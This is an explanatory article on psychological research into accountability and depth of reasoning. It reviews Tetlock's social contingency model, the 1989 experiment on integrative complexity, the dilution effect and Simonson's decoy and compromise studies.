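# Accountability and depth of reasoning: when outside justification replaces personal scrutiny

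## What do accountability, external justification and depth of reasoning mean?

In the psychology of judgment, accountability is the expectation that one may have to explain and justify a judgment to someone else. The systematic review *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. People who expect to have to justify a judgment sometimes think harder about it. At other times they stop thinking once they find an answer that will satisfy whoever asks.

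Suppose a manager has to approve a report that recommends closing a warehouse. She signs it after a consultant who has read it tells her it is sound, or after she pastes it into a chatbot that advises approval. She is accountable because she expects that her director may ask about the decision. If he does, she can say that the consultant or the chatbot recommended it. This is an external justification, which defends a judgment on grounds from outside one's own reasoning. Her scrutiny is the effort she put into testing the report's claims before she accepted them. Her signature doesn't show whether she read all forty pages and agreed with them or read only the title.

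Managers constantly have to give reasons for what they do. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agencies, points out that this is true even of chief executives. It also notes that few researchers had tested accountability on actual managers, and it helped fill the gap by simulating a meeting about advertising copy with agency staff. Many of the other experiments used students in laboratories.

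### Who answers to whom, and for what

*An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) divides the expectation into parts. An accountable person believes that somebody whose opinion counts may evaluate her decision, that she may have to explain it, and that some reward or penalty depends on the result. The paper follows the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose model has shaped most of this research, in treating accountability as a state of mind, so the evaluation need never happen. In this sense, a manager is barely accountable if she believes that nobody uses her company's elaborate review system.

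Experimenters therefore cannot assume that telling people they are accountable makes them feel accountable. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002) asked 150 students to write a short essay on whether the United States should explore Saturn, and then to grade their own work. Some expected to defend their grades, under their own names, to a graduate student who had won many writing awards. Others expected to defend them in writing but anonymously, and the rest did not have to defend theirs. On an 11-point scale, the named students gave themselves 7.21 on average and the unaccountable students 8.27. The anonymous group, at 7.94, did not differ reliably from the unaccountable one. So in this task, expecting to explain their grades had little effect on students unless they could be identified. In a check on the instructions, 21 of the 49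 anonymous students who answered said they would not have to justify their grades, although the experimenters had just told them they would. Of the 44 unaccountable students who answered, 16 thought they would have to.

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) explain that accountability can vary in who must answer to whom for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences for success or failure. Experiments have concentrated on a few of these variations.

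Accountability can vary in whether the person knows what the audience thinks. If a manager has heard her director say that a warehouse must close, she knows which answer he will accept. If she doesn't know what he wants, she has to prepare for objections from either side.

It also matters when the manager learns that she will have to answer for the decision. She may find out while she is still making up her mind, or only after she has signed, when she has a position to protect. Researchers sometimes vary a related kind of timing. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989), every accountable participant knew from the start that a discussion was coming, and the experimenters varied whether people wrote down their thoughts before or after committing themselves to an opinion.

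Accountability also varies in what the audience judges. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe the two pure cases. Under process accountability, the audience looks at how the manager reached her decision, such as whether she compared alternatives or checked the cost figures. Under outcome accountability, it looks at how the decision turned out, and a careful decision that lost money counts against her. Most real organisations mix the two. Patil and her co-authors add that a word or two can turn a request ("We ask that you explain") into an order ("you will be required to explain"), and the manager may infer from the wording how far the audience trusts her.

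A general call for more accountability is too vague because the effect on judgment depends on the form accountability takes. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms do not improve judgment. The form he credits with making people more self-critical requires an audience they respect and whose views they do not know, and no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

### What a person can point to

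External justifications come in four main forms, and they differ in what they offer a person who would rather not look further.

The simplest external justification is the audience's own known view. If the director wants the warehouse closed, a manager who recommends closure hardly needs an argument, because the person judging her already agrees. Tetlock calls this the acceptability heuristic, a low-effort strategy of adopting the view the audience is known to favour.

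Advice from another person works differently. The consultant may not know what the director wants, but he offers expertise and can share the blame if the closure goes badly. The manager can also question him, ask to see his calculations and find out how often he has been right, so his advice can prompt scrutiny as easily as replace it.

A rule or procedure gives more impersonal cover. For example, the company may have a checklist for closures, and the report meets every item on it. But the checklist's author wrote it before this warehouse came up, so it includes only what they foresaw. Patil and colleagues see a problem for the laboratory evidence, because participants in experiments on process accountability usually do not know which procedures their evaluator thinks are good. They therefore have to find an approach they could defend to almost anyone. Employees do know, so they can follow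 the accepted procedure and point to it afterwards, even where it is defective. Patil and colleagues present this as a possibility in organisations, and the experiments they review were not designed to detect it.

The remaining form is the output of a machine, and it matters a good deal whether that output includes reasons. A bare risk score gives the manager nothing to examine except the system's track record, if she can get it. A chatbot that writes three paragraphs on freight costs and lease terms gives her claims she could check, but also wording for her memo to the board. She can repeat the paragraphs without checking any of the claims, and a reader of the memo will have trouble telling whether she did the reasoning herself.

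In epistemology, the study of knowledge, "justification" has a different meaning. A justified belief is roughly one that a person has good grounds to hold, whether or not anybody will ever ask about it. On some theories, the person need not even be able to state those grounds. Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, in its simplest version, counts a belief as justified if a reliable process produced it. Philosophers call such theories "externalist", but this term is unrelated to external justification in the sense of justifying oneself to other people.

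A person can have a good defence for a belief without good grounds for it, or good grounds without a good defence. A consultant with a famous name and a poor record gives the manager an excellent defence but weak grounds. If she relies instead on a warehouse clerk who has been right about every closure for twenty years, her grounds are strong, though her defence may not impress the board. Often a belief has both, because people ordinarily find things out by relying on others who know more. An external justification therefore only removes one of the pressures to reason, and does not prove that anyone reasoned badly.

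### How researchers measure depth

Researchers can't observe the depth of someone's thinking directly, so they score evidence of it. Many of the accountability experiments use thought listing, in which participants write down whatever occurs to them about an issue and coders then analyze the text. Tetlock and colleagues used this method in 1989 to study opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear weapons freeze and capital punishment.

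People may write down what they would like others to believe they were thinking. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of the field made it a main question whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think. To address this problem, the experimenters in the 1989 study promised all participants that their listed thoughts would be confidential, and told the accountable participants that a discussion partner would see their answers on the opinion scales. This helps, though participants who expect to defend their opinions may still use the list to rehearse their arguments.

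Coders often score such texts for integrative complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. The score reflects how many distinct considerations the writer recognises (differentiation) and how far the writer connects them (integration). Integration requires differentiation, since a single consideration has nothing to connect to. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the scale with examples about capital punishment.

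A writer who scores 1 presents only one side, calling the death penalty barbaric, saying that civilised societies do not kill to avenge crimes, and claiming not to understand how anyone could disagree. A writer who scores 3 says that some crimes are so terrible that they seem to demand death, but that courts make mistakes and might execute an innocent person. The writer does not relate these two considerations. A writer who scores 5 explains that people disagree because victims and offenders see the matter differently, then takes a position that accounts for this conflict, supporting execution only where guilt is beyond doubt and the crime is exceptionally vicious. A score of 7 would require an intricate account of how several values trade off against one another. Even scores mark transitions between these levels.

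Two trained coders scored the texts, one of whom didn't know the hypotheses or which condition each text came from. Their scores correlated at .87, which is good agreement for this kind of judgment. Most of the scale went unused. No text scored a 7, and the group averages ranged from 1.32 to 2.05. A half-point difference between groups in such a study probably means that more people in one group mentioned a second consideration, not that the groups reasoned in very different ways.

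The score describes a piece of thinking at a particular time. *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010), a review of three decades of work on political figures, distinguishes it from conceptual complexity, a person's stable tendency to think in a more or less complex way across situations. Experiments depend on this distinction because a fixed trait would not change when an audience appeared.

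Integrative complexity also doesn't measure the quality of thinking. It captures the structure of thoughts but not their content, according to the short guide from UBC's *Suedfeld's Integrative Complexity Research*. A person can score high by subtly weighing four irrelevant facts against each other and still reach a false conclusion, while someone who immediately sees that the report has added up the costs wrongly needs only one consideration and would score 1. Prevailing political opinion can also affect scores. Participants in the 1989 study listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones. Complexity was correlated with the number of conservative thoughts (.34) but hardly with the number of liberal thoughts (.07), because conservative points tended to enter as qualifications to a liberal argument. In a conservative town the pattern might well be reversed.

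A cruder measure is the balance of thoughts for and against. Tetlock and colleagues divided the number of liberal or conservative thoughts, whichever was larger, by the total number of thoughts, including neutral ones. Four thoughts in favour of the death penalty and one against give 4/5, or 0.8, and a wholly one-sided list gives 1. The index correlated strongly with complexity (−.80), so the two should not count as independent evidence. A weakness of the index is that two thoughts for and two against get the same score, 0.5, as two for and two neutral, although the second list contains no objections.

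Other measures don't rely on the text. Time is the easiest to record, and longer deliberation is the effect of accountability that experimenters report most often. But a slow decision may come from doubt, careful reading or the effort of composing an excuse, so it helps to pair time with another measure, such as recall, which at least shows whether people took in the material. In an experiment with professional regulators and students, summarised by Accountable Governance, a research site at Utrecht University, the researchers also looked at how accurately people recalled the case material and whether they gave undue weight to whatever they had read last.

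Researchers can also put each piece of evidence behind a link and count the links people open. For the manager, they would record whether she went on from the summary to open the lease and the freight figures. The count doesn't measure what she did with the documents after opening them, and it underrates experts, who may open only the one document they know matters.

The override rate is the share of the recommendations a person consults that she then rejects. A high rate does not by itself show vigilance. Suppose an adviser makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 80 are right. A manager who rejects exactly the 20 wrong ones makes 100 correct decisions. A manager who rejects 20 at random will, on average, reject 16 good recommendations and 4 bad ones, which leaves her with 68 correct decisions, fewer than the 80 she would have made by accepting every recommendation. Both have an override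 rate of 20 per cent. The rate is informative only when researchers know which recommendations were wrong and report the rejections of good and bad advice separately.

A low rate is no easier to interpret, because the manager may have followed the consultant's advice after checking the figures and finding them correct. Agreement with an audience is hard to interpret for the same reason. In the 1989 experiment, people moved towards their audience's known opinions only when they had first had time to write out their thoughts, so at least some of the conformity came through reasoning.

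## When does having to answer to someone make people think less?

By the mid-1980s, the research on accountability looked contradictory. Negotiators who expected to justify a deal to the group they represented had more trouble reaching a compromise, probably because the group wanted them to look tough. In some other experiments, people who expected to justify their views weighed evidence more carefully, while in others, accountable people put their effort into defending decisions that had already gone wrong.

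In his social contingency model, Philip Tetlock proposed that how people cope with accountability depends on whether they know what their audience thinks and whether they have already committed themselves to a position.

### Three ways of coping with an audience

Tetlock set out the model in a 1985 chapter. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of the chapter, he suggested studying decision makers as politicians who want to keep the approval of the people they answer to. He thought psychologists had spent too long studying them as isolated processors of information. He also assumed that people avoid mental effort when they can.

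Suppose the manager who has to decide about the warehouse learns that her director wants it closed before she has taken a position herself. The model predicts that she will use the acceptability heuristic and agree with him without weighing the arguments.

If she doesn't know what the director thinks, she can't adopt his view, so her best protection is to work out the objections on both sides before he raises them. Tetlock calls this preemptive self-criticism.

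Now suppose she has already told the board that the warehouse should close. Changing her mind would make her look weak, and listing the objections would help her critics. Tetlock expects her to think mostly about why she was right, which he calls defensive bolstering.

People can use either the acceptability heuristic or defensive bolstering instead of self-criticism, but only the heuristic is supposed to save effort. A Grantome abstract for a grant to fund 12 later experiments on the model classes self-justification and self-criticism as demanding strategies and attitude shifting as the easy one. For example, a manager who stays up all night writing a defence of her decision is thinking hard, even if she never asks whether the decision was wrong.

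People can also combine strategies. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that someone facing an unknown audience might guess at its views, move towards them and still prepare for objections, and so end up with a complicated position somewhere in the middle. She might also pick the middle of the scale just because it is unlikely to annoy anyone.

### The evidence before 1989

Several of Tetlock's own experiments supported the optimistic part of the model. In a 1983 study, participants judged a murder case. People in such tasks tend to give too much weight to the evidence they see first (the primacy effect). Accountable participants showed less of this bias and were more willing to revise their first impressions, but only if they were told they were accountable before they saw the evidence rather than after.

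A 1985 experiment examined overattribution, the tendency to explain people's behavior by their character or beliefs and overlook the pressures on them. For example, readers of an essay often assume that the writer believes its argument, even when someone else chose the writer's side. Accountable readers gave more weight to that pressure. Tetlock and Kim (1987) asked people to predict how others would respond to personality questions. Accountable participants were less overconfident, meaning their stated certainty was closer to how often they were right.

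Tetlock and Kim's results suggest that accountability did more in these studies than make people care about the task, because it reduced overconfidence, whereas making a judgment more important has increased it. Expecting to talk to someone isn't enough. In the 1985 work, people who expected to pass on their views to a listener who knew nothing of the subject became more prone to overattribution. Accountability helped when people expected to have to justify their views to someone who might know as much as they did.

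Another 1983 experiment varied what participants knew about their audience. As Psych Safety describes it, participants who expected to answer to someone with known liberal or conservative views moved their stated positions towards that person's, but their thinking became neither more nor less complex. Participants who didn't know the other person's views kept their positions but thought in more complex ways.

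The best-known early evidence of bolstering came from Fox and Staw (1979), who studied decision makers responsible for a failing policy. Those with little job security and a sceptical board to answer to put the most additional resources into it. Accountable participants also found it harder to write off sunk costs, which can't be recovered. A person using the acceptability heuristic would have backed away from the policy because the board plainly doubted it. These decision makers did the opposite, as the model predicts for people who are already committed. However, the result doesn't isolate the effect of having to explain oneself, because the most committed group also feared losing their jobs. People in that position may gamble on a recovery because admitting failure would get them fired anyway.

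### The 1989 experiment

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger designed their 1989 experiment to produce all three strategies. They randomly assigned 325 people to eight groups and asked for their views on four then-controversial issues: affirmative action quotas, capital punishment, tuition at the University of California and a freeze on nuclear weapons.

The experimenters told a quarter of the participants that nobody would connect them with their answers. They told the rest that they would have to explain and justify their opinions to another participant while being tape-recorded. Some of these accountable participants learned nothing about the other person. Others learned that the person held consistently liberal views (for affirmative action and the freeze, against capital punishment and tuition) or consistently conservative ones.

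Half the participants had five minutes to write down their thoughts on each issue and then marked their opinions on seven-point scales, such as one from "unfair" to "fair". The other half marked the scales first and wrote afterwards, when they already had a position to defend. Accountable participants signed their names, which was meant to make them feel personally responsible for their opinions.

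The instructions seem to have worked. Accountable participants rated their nervousness at 4.30 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.11 for the others. The accountable participants were also more embarrassed and uncomfortable, although they said they had more fun.

Coders then scored the written thoughts for integrative complexity, on the scale from 1 to 7. The averages were:

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before committing | Thoughts written after committing |
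|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who did not know their audience's views and had not yet taken a position had the highest score in the table, 0.49 points above unaccountable people who wrote at the same stage. The paper gives no standardised effect size, but one can be estimated from its F tests. For two groups of about equal size, the difference between their means, in standard deviations, is roughly 2√(F/df), where df is the error degrees of freedom. Here F is 15.51 and df is 80, which gives 0.88. This is a large effect for social psychology, though only half a point on the complexity scale. The difference was statistically significant for three of the four issues and ran in the same direction for the fourth, tuition.

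### What knowing the audience changed

Before committing themselves, participants who expected to meet a liberal scored 1.66 and those who expected to meet a conservative scored 1.76, both slightly above the 1.56 of participants who answered to nobody. The table therefore doesn't support the common description of this research as showing that a known audience makes people stop thinking.

Expecting to answer to an audience with unknown views raised the complexity of participants' thinking by 0.49 points. The gain was 0.10 points when they knew the audience was liberal and 0.20 when they knew it was conservative. Knowing the audience's views therefore removed about 80 per cent of the gain in the first case and 60 per cent in the second, so their thinking was roughly as complex as it would have been if they had not expected to answer to anyone.

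Tetlock and colleagues don't report a direct comparison of the known-audience groups with the unaccountable group. Their other tests imply a standard deviation of about 0.56 and groups of about 40 people. With those figures, neither the conservative-audience group's 0.20-point advantage nor the liberal-audience group's smaller one reaches conventional statistical significance. The data are consistent with a modest gain or no gain, but not with a large loss. The scores had room to fall, since three groups in the other half of the experiment scored below 1.50.

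The result is complicated by the finding that a known conservative audience encouraged mixed thoughts about as much as an unknown audience did. On an index of one-sidedness, where 1 means that every thought favours the same side, people facing a conservative scored 0.74 and people facing an unknown audience scored 0.75. Those facing a liberal scored 0.82, the same as people facing nobody. The participants were mostly liberal, so preparing to meet a conservative brought the other side's arguments to mind, while preparing to meet a liberal mostly gave them more of what they already thought.

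People may therefore think better when they know their audience disagrees with them than when they know it agrees, though the 1989 evidence for this is mixed. Among people who expected to answer to a liberal, those with more conservative opinions wrote more complex and less one-sided thoughts. Liberals who expected to answer to a conservative showed no such tendency. Tetlock and colleagues attributed the difference to the liberal mood among the students rather than to a general difference between liberals and conservatives. Most other students would still have agreed with a liberal who expected to argue with one conservative.

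An audience with known views changed which thoughts people wrote down but hardly affected how many, which is further evidence against the idea that these people stopped thinking early. Before committing to a position, unaccountable participants listed an average of 2.53 liberal or conservative thoughts per issue. The average was also 2.53 for participants with an unknown audience, 2.49 for those with a liberal audience and 2.42 for those with a conservative one.

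But the experiment gave people little chance to stop early. Everyone had five minutes for each issue and was told to list all their thoughts and feelings about it. A manager who knows what her director wants can sign off after thirty seconds. To find out whether she would, researchers would have to let people decide how long to think.

### What commitment changed

Accountability lowered complexity only among people who had already committed themselves. In that half of the experiment, participants who answered to nobody averaged 1.64, compared with 1.39 for those who answered to an unknown audience, 1.32 for those who answered to a liberal and 1.47 for those who answered to a conservative.

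The drops for the unknown and liberal audiences are each about 0.8 standard deviations, calculated as before. The evidence for a drop with the conservative audience is weaker. Its F of 2.70 corresponds to a probability of about .10 in a two-sided test, and the paper's figure of .05 fits a one-sided test.

The reversal is clearest for the unknown audience. Participants in both orders knew from the start that they would have the same conversation with the same sort of stranger. Those who wrote before marking their opinions scored 2.05, and those who wrote afterwards scored 1.39, a difference of more than one standard deviation. An unknown audience therefore makes people self-critical only if they haven't yet taken a stand when they write.

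Among people who didn't have to answer to anyone, those who marked their opinions on a scale before writing down their thoughts wrote thoughts no less complex than those who hadn't. Tetlock had expected commitment to simplify thinking even without an audience, because research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, suggested that people would justify their choices to themselves. But an anonymous mark on a scale is a very weak commitment, so people might still justify themselves privately after a choice that required a sacrifice.

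People who committed to an opinion first listed between 2.67 and 2.97 thoughts that took a side on each issue, more than any group that wrote its thoughts first. Most of the additional thoughts were liberal, which was also the participants' usual position. Their thoughts also matched their stated opinions more closely, as the correlation between the number of liberal thoughts and the liberalism of the opinions rose from .60 to .74. This can reasonably be called less scrutiny, but probably not less effort.

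These thoughts came after people had given their opinions, so low scores after commitment don't show that the opinions were careless. The danger is in how people treat later evidence. If the manager has publicly recommended closing the warehouse, she may search new freight figures only for support. The 1989 participants received no new evidence, so Fox and Staw's experiment, in which people had to decide whether to put more into an already failing policy, is closer to this situation.

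Personality explained little of this. Dogmatic people wrote somewhat simpler thoughts, but accountability affected them no differently from others. The paper describes socially anxious people as more self-critical before an unknown audience and more defensive when they had committed themselves and expected to meet a conservative. Both correlations are weak evidence, because each rests on about 40 people and the printed sign of the first contradicts the paper's description of it.

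### Why conformity may take work

The acceptability heuristic is supposed to be quick. If people copy their audience's opinion automatically, they should do it whether or not they have had time to think. Tetlock and colleagues tested this by comparing the opinions of people who wrote before marking the scales with those of people who marked the scales first.

Higher scores on the opinion scale indicate more liberal views. Among people who wrote first, the unaccountable group averaged 4.80. Those expecting a liberal averaged 5.49 and those expecting a conservative 4.37, so both groups had moved towards their audience. Among people who marked their opinions first, the averages were 4.64, 4.71 and 4.67. The accountable groups here had hardly moved, although they knew just as much about the person they were going to meet.

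This result surprised the experimenters and made them doubt their own term. They concluded that people had changed their opinions by trying to imagine how the other person saw the issue, which takes work. The thoughts people wrote down fit this account. Those who expected to answer to a liberal listed more liberal thoughts than those who didn't have to answer to anyone (2.00 per issue against 1.75) and fewer conservative ones (0.49 against 0.78). When the experimenters controlled for these thoughts, the audience's effect on opinions shrank but didn't disappear.

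Another possible explanation is that people used the five minutes of writing to work out what the other person would like to hear, and their lists may contain arguments they were preparing for the conversation. The statistical adjustment can't distinguish people who were persuaded by the liberal arguments from people who had decided to agree and then collected liberal arguments. In either case, the conformity didn't come from a failure to think, because the people who had no chance to think beforehand kept their own opinions.

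The experiment therefore supports the acceptability heuristic's account of which positions people adopt, but not its account of how they reach them. People might still conform without effort when the issue matters less to them, or when the audience, such as an employer, has more power over them than a fellow student does.

### Do people think differently or only talk differently?

Accountable people may produce balanced sentences in order to look reasonable, without having considered the other side seriously. Psychologists call this impression management.

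In *Assessing Integrative Complexity at a Distance*, Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock defend drawing conclusions about thought from texts because thought processes must underlie communication. This argument is stronger for high complexity scores than for low ones. A person can't easily write that victims and offenders see an execution differently, and explain how the two views relate, without having had that thought, but they can have the thought and leave it out. The people who wrote simple, one-sided lists after committing themselves may have seen the objections and chosen not to record them. The evidence that an unknown audience makes people more self-critical is therefore stronger than the evidence that commitment makes them less so.

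The murder-trial study offers better evidence that accountability can change thinking itself. Accountability reduced the primacy effect only when participants learned before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their verdicts, which suggests that it changed how they took the evidence in. If they had only wanted to seem careful, they could have done so even when they learned this afterward. Tetlock also found that accountable participants remembered the evidence better, which is hard to fake.

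A direct way to test a change of opinion is to remove the audience and see whether the change lasts. In an interview with Beck (2017), published as *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock describes "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's view and return once the audience has gone. He adds that people sometimes move deliberately and sometimes without noticing. The 1989 experimenters measured opinions only once, while participants still expected the conversation, so they could not tell a lasting change from a temporary one.

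Tetlock and colleagues think both explanations can be true. Someone preparing for an argument may look for reasons that will impress her opponent and convince herself in the process. Still, the two effects can have different consequences. Tetlock and Mellers, writing about intelligence analysts, distinguish what analysts say they think from how they actually think. An analyst who privately doubts a report but tells a minister what he wants to hear could still reveal her doubts to a superior who asked in the right way. If accountability has made her stop looking for problems, she has no doubts to reveal.

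### Do the results hold up?

Two later tests, both student theses, gave little support to the finding that people think in more complex ways when they don't know their audience's views. Ploger (2018), in *The Effect of Accountability on Dialectical and Elaborative Complexity*, asked 185 undergraduates for their views on abortion, immigration, climate change and gun ownership. Some expected to explain their views to a person whose opinions they didn't know, and the others expected to remain anonymous. Accountability did not reliably increase integrative complexity (p = .324). It also did not shift people from elaborative complexity, which develops one side of an argument in detail, towards dialectical complexity, which weighs opposing sides.

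If Ploger's two groups were of similar size, an effect as large as the one in 1989 would almost certainly have shown up, but he could have missed a much smaller one. Significantly more people also dropped out of the accountable group, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to argue about abortion with a stranger. Dropping out is itself a way of coping with accountability, and it isn't among the social contingency model's three strategies.

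In the other thesis, *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Some expected to answer to a supervisor for their ratings, and the experimenter told half the women that the supervisor had rated the interviewer poorly. Accountable raters who knew this gave harsher ratings, and the overall level of their ratings was less accurate, which is what the acceptability heuristic would produce. But accountable raters who did not know the supervisor's view did not show the expected increase in complexity.

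Reviews of the published literature will usually miss a thesis that found no effect. The large review of accountability experiments by Aleksovska and colleagues (2019), for example, drew on journal articles, books and conference papers, according to its supplement. If experiments that found more complex thinking were easier to publish, the published record makes the effect look more dependable than it is. These two theses can't establish that this happened, but they are a reason not to treat 0.88 as the typical size of the effect.

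Later experiments with other measures have also found little effect. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) taught people to make numerical judgments from several cues, then made them justify their judgments on randomly chosen trials. In two experiments, this changed neither their accuracy nor the mental process they seemed to be using. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* (2022) tested whether accountability reduces bias in favour of attractive people, in samples of about 1,000 and 740. The effects were 0.03 and 0.004 standard deviations, and the confidence intervals rule out anything much above 0.16. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (2025) found that neither process nor outcome accountability improved people's moral judgments.

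None of these three repeats the 1989 design, and a bias about faces may not respond to the kind of thinking that helps someone discuss capital punishment. Still, they show that asking people to justify themselves often changes nothing measurable. Reviewers have mostly responded by adding conditions. Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, propose a framework that uses several factors to predict when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (2024) still calls accountability promising, provided that people can pay enough attention to how they are deciding. A theory with enough conditions can fit almost any result after the fact, so tests are useful when researchers state beforehand which condition applies. The 1989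 experiment did this, and two of its predictions failed. People did not shift their opinions regardless of timing, and private commitment did not simplify their thoughts.

Outside the laboratory, it is often hard to tell which condition applies. A manager has usually worked for her director long enough to guess his views, and she has probably already said something about the warehouse. She may also answer to several people who want different things. *Do the Right Thing* found that advertising staff who had to justify their responses leaned towards the style of reasoning their department respected. Account managers and researchers tend to answer to people who like numbers, while creative staff answer to people who value empathy and personal judgment. Accountability could therefore lead two colleagues at the same agency to judge the same advertisement using opposite styles of reasoning.

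## Does thinking harder for an audience produce better judgments?

When accountability makes people think in more complex ways, their judgments don't always improve. They can spend the extra thought on facts that don't matter, or on finding the choice that will be easiest to explain.

In their 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock argue that accountability should reduce a bias if the bias comes from a lack of effort or attention and the better answer doesn't look harder to defend than the biased one. The primacy effect in Tetlock's murder-case study, which accountability reduced, meets both conditions. Jurors can correct it by paying attention to the later evidence, and nobody would criticise them for doing so.

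Accountability should have no effect on a bias that comes only from not knowing a formal rule. For example, someone who has never learned that small samples vary more than large ones is unlikely to work it out just because they expect to be interviewed about their answer. Accountability should make a bias worse when the biased answer is the easiest to defend, or when the mistake is using irrelevant information.

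### Irrelevant facts

Suppose someone has to predict the grade point average of Robert, a student at a university where the average is about 3.0 out of 4. She learns that he studies 31 hours a week and predicts 3.6. She then learns that he is cheerful and plays tennis a few times a month. If these facts have nothing to do with grades, her prediction should stay at 3.6. But people tend to move their predictions back towards the average, perhaps to 3.3. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, because irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant evidence.

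The usual explanation is that people predict by resemblance. A student who studies all week resembles the typical high achiever, and details about tennis and cheerfulness make him resemble that type less.

In *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) gave this task to 160 undergraduates. Some read that Robert studied 31 hours a week and others that he studied three. Some learned nothing else, while others also read irrelevant facts or additional relevant ones. The experimenters had asked other students to rate a long list of facts, and used as irrelevant only those that at least 80 per cent of these students considered useless for predicting grades.

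Half the participants believed their answers were confidential. The other half knew from the start that researchers would interview them on tape about how they had formed their impressions. This second group didn't know the interviewers' views and hadn't yet committed to a position, so they faced the kind of accountability that had reduced bias in Tetlock's earlier experiments.

The table shows how far the average prediction was from 3.0, in either direction:

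| What participants knew about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Study hours and facts pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Irrelevant facts reduced the effect of study hours on predicted grades by about 45 per cent among participants who did not have to justify their predictions, and by 82 per cent among those who did. Given these facts, accountable participants predicted nearly the same grades for a student who studied 31 hours a week as for one who studied three. The same pattern appeared when participants judged how likely it was that a psychotherapy patient abused children.

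Accountable participants responded more strongly to everything they read, whether or not it was useful. They don't seem to have simply avoided strong predictions because average ones are safer. When they knew only Robert's study hours, their predictions were as far from the average as anyone's, and when they had more good evidence pointing the same way, they moved further from the average than unaccountable participants did.

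The accountable participants' writing shows a lot of effort. When given irrelevant facts, they scored 2.10 for integrative complexity, compared with 1.50 for the others. One reasoned that Robert must be emotionally unstable because he had never dated anyone for more than two months. Another thought his cheerfulness meant he was superficial, and a third thought his sports showed energy, which would help his grades.

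It is less clear that complex thinking caused the extra dilution. When people saw irrelevant facts, accountability correlated at −.36 with how far their predictions of Robert's grades were from the average, and at −.21 after the experimenters controlled for complexity. This suggests that complexity explains part of the effect, though the experimenters measured complexity rather than varying it.

Tetlock and Boettger also give a reason not to call the effect a mistake. In ordinary conversation, people don't mention someone's tennis habits unless they matter. The experimenter had mentioned them, so participants could reasonably assume they were relevant, especially if they expected researchers to ask how they had used the information. The instructions did say that the facts might not be useful, but this may not have overcome the strong habit of assuming that what people mention is relevant.

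If the objection is right, dilution should be weaker when nobody has selected the facts. That doesn't help the manager with the warehouse report very much, because she will also assume that the consultant had a reason to include all forty pages. If she expects questions from her director, she may try to find a use for each page.

### The easiest choice to defend

Choices between products often have no correct answer, but they can still be inconsistent. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who can't tell which option they prefer choose the one they can best support with reasons. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, extended this idea to many other decisions and argued that people look for reasons to justify their choices to themselves as well as to others.

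Simonson asked students to choose between two six-packs of beer. One cost $1.90 and had a quality rating of 65, and the other cost $2.80 and had a rating of 75. Of these students, 69 per cent chose the $2.80 beer. He gave other students a third option as well, which cost $3.10 and was also rated 75. Although the third beer cost more than the $2.80 beer and had the same rating, the share choosing the $2.80 beer rose to 77 per cent.

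When the third beer instead cost $2.20 and had a rating of 65, it was clearly worse than the $1.90 beer, and the share choosing the $1.90 beer rose from 31 to 43 per cent. This is the attraction effect, in which an inferior option (a decoy) makes people more likely to choose the option that beats it. It violates regularity, a basic principle of most theories of choice, which holds that adding an option can't make an existing one more popular.

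The decoy gives people a reason they can use to justify their choice. A student who picks the $2.80 beer can point out that it is better than the $3.10 one, which is true however someone weighs price against quality. This doesn't show that it is better than the $1.90 beer, but it is a safe argument to use with people whose tastes she doesn't know.

Simonson therefore expected accountability to strengthen the decoy effect. Some of his 372 students chose anonymously. He told the others that a booklet would list their choices by name and that their class would evaluate them. Among the anonymous students, 67 per cent chose the $2.80 beer when the decoy made it look good and 57 per cent when the decoy favoured its rival, a gap of 10 percentage points. Among the accountable students, the figures were 87 and 53 per cent, a gap of 34 points. Accountability widened the gap by an average of 17 points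 across the two beers and two cars he tested.

Simonson also estimated a logit model that adjusts for how important each student had said price, quality and the other attributes were. In this model, beating a decoy multiplied the odds of choosing a product over a given rival by about 3.2 (e<sup>1.17</sup>) for anonymous students and about 5.0 (e<sup>1.17 + 0.44</sup>) for accountable ones.

The students also seem to have guessed at their classmates' tastes. When the decoy favoured the cheap beer, 44 per cent of accountable students chose it, hardly more than the 42 per cent of anonymous ones. Simonson suggests they expected the class to think better of someone who bought the higher-quality beer.

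He made the same prediction for the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular because it is in the middle. One calculator had 16 functions and a 3 per cent chance of needing repair within two years. It was chosen by 26 per cent of students when the alternatives had 24 and 32 functions and were less reliable, but by 48 per cent when the alternatives had 8 and 24 functions, which made it the middle option. Across all products, being in the middle added an average of 17.5 percentage points.

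Accountability made the compromise effect stronger in a pilot study of 147 students. In the main study, it added only 2.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The increase was significant at Simonson's own university, where students took the threat of evaluation more seriously. But this is weak evidence, because he split the sample after seeing the overall result.

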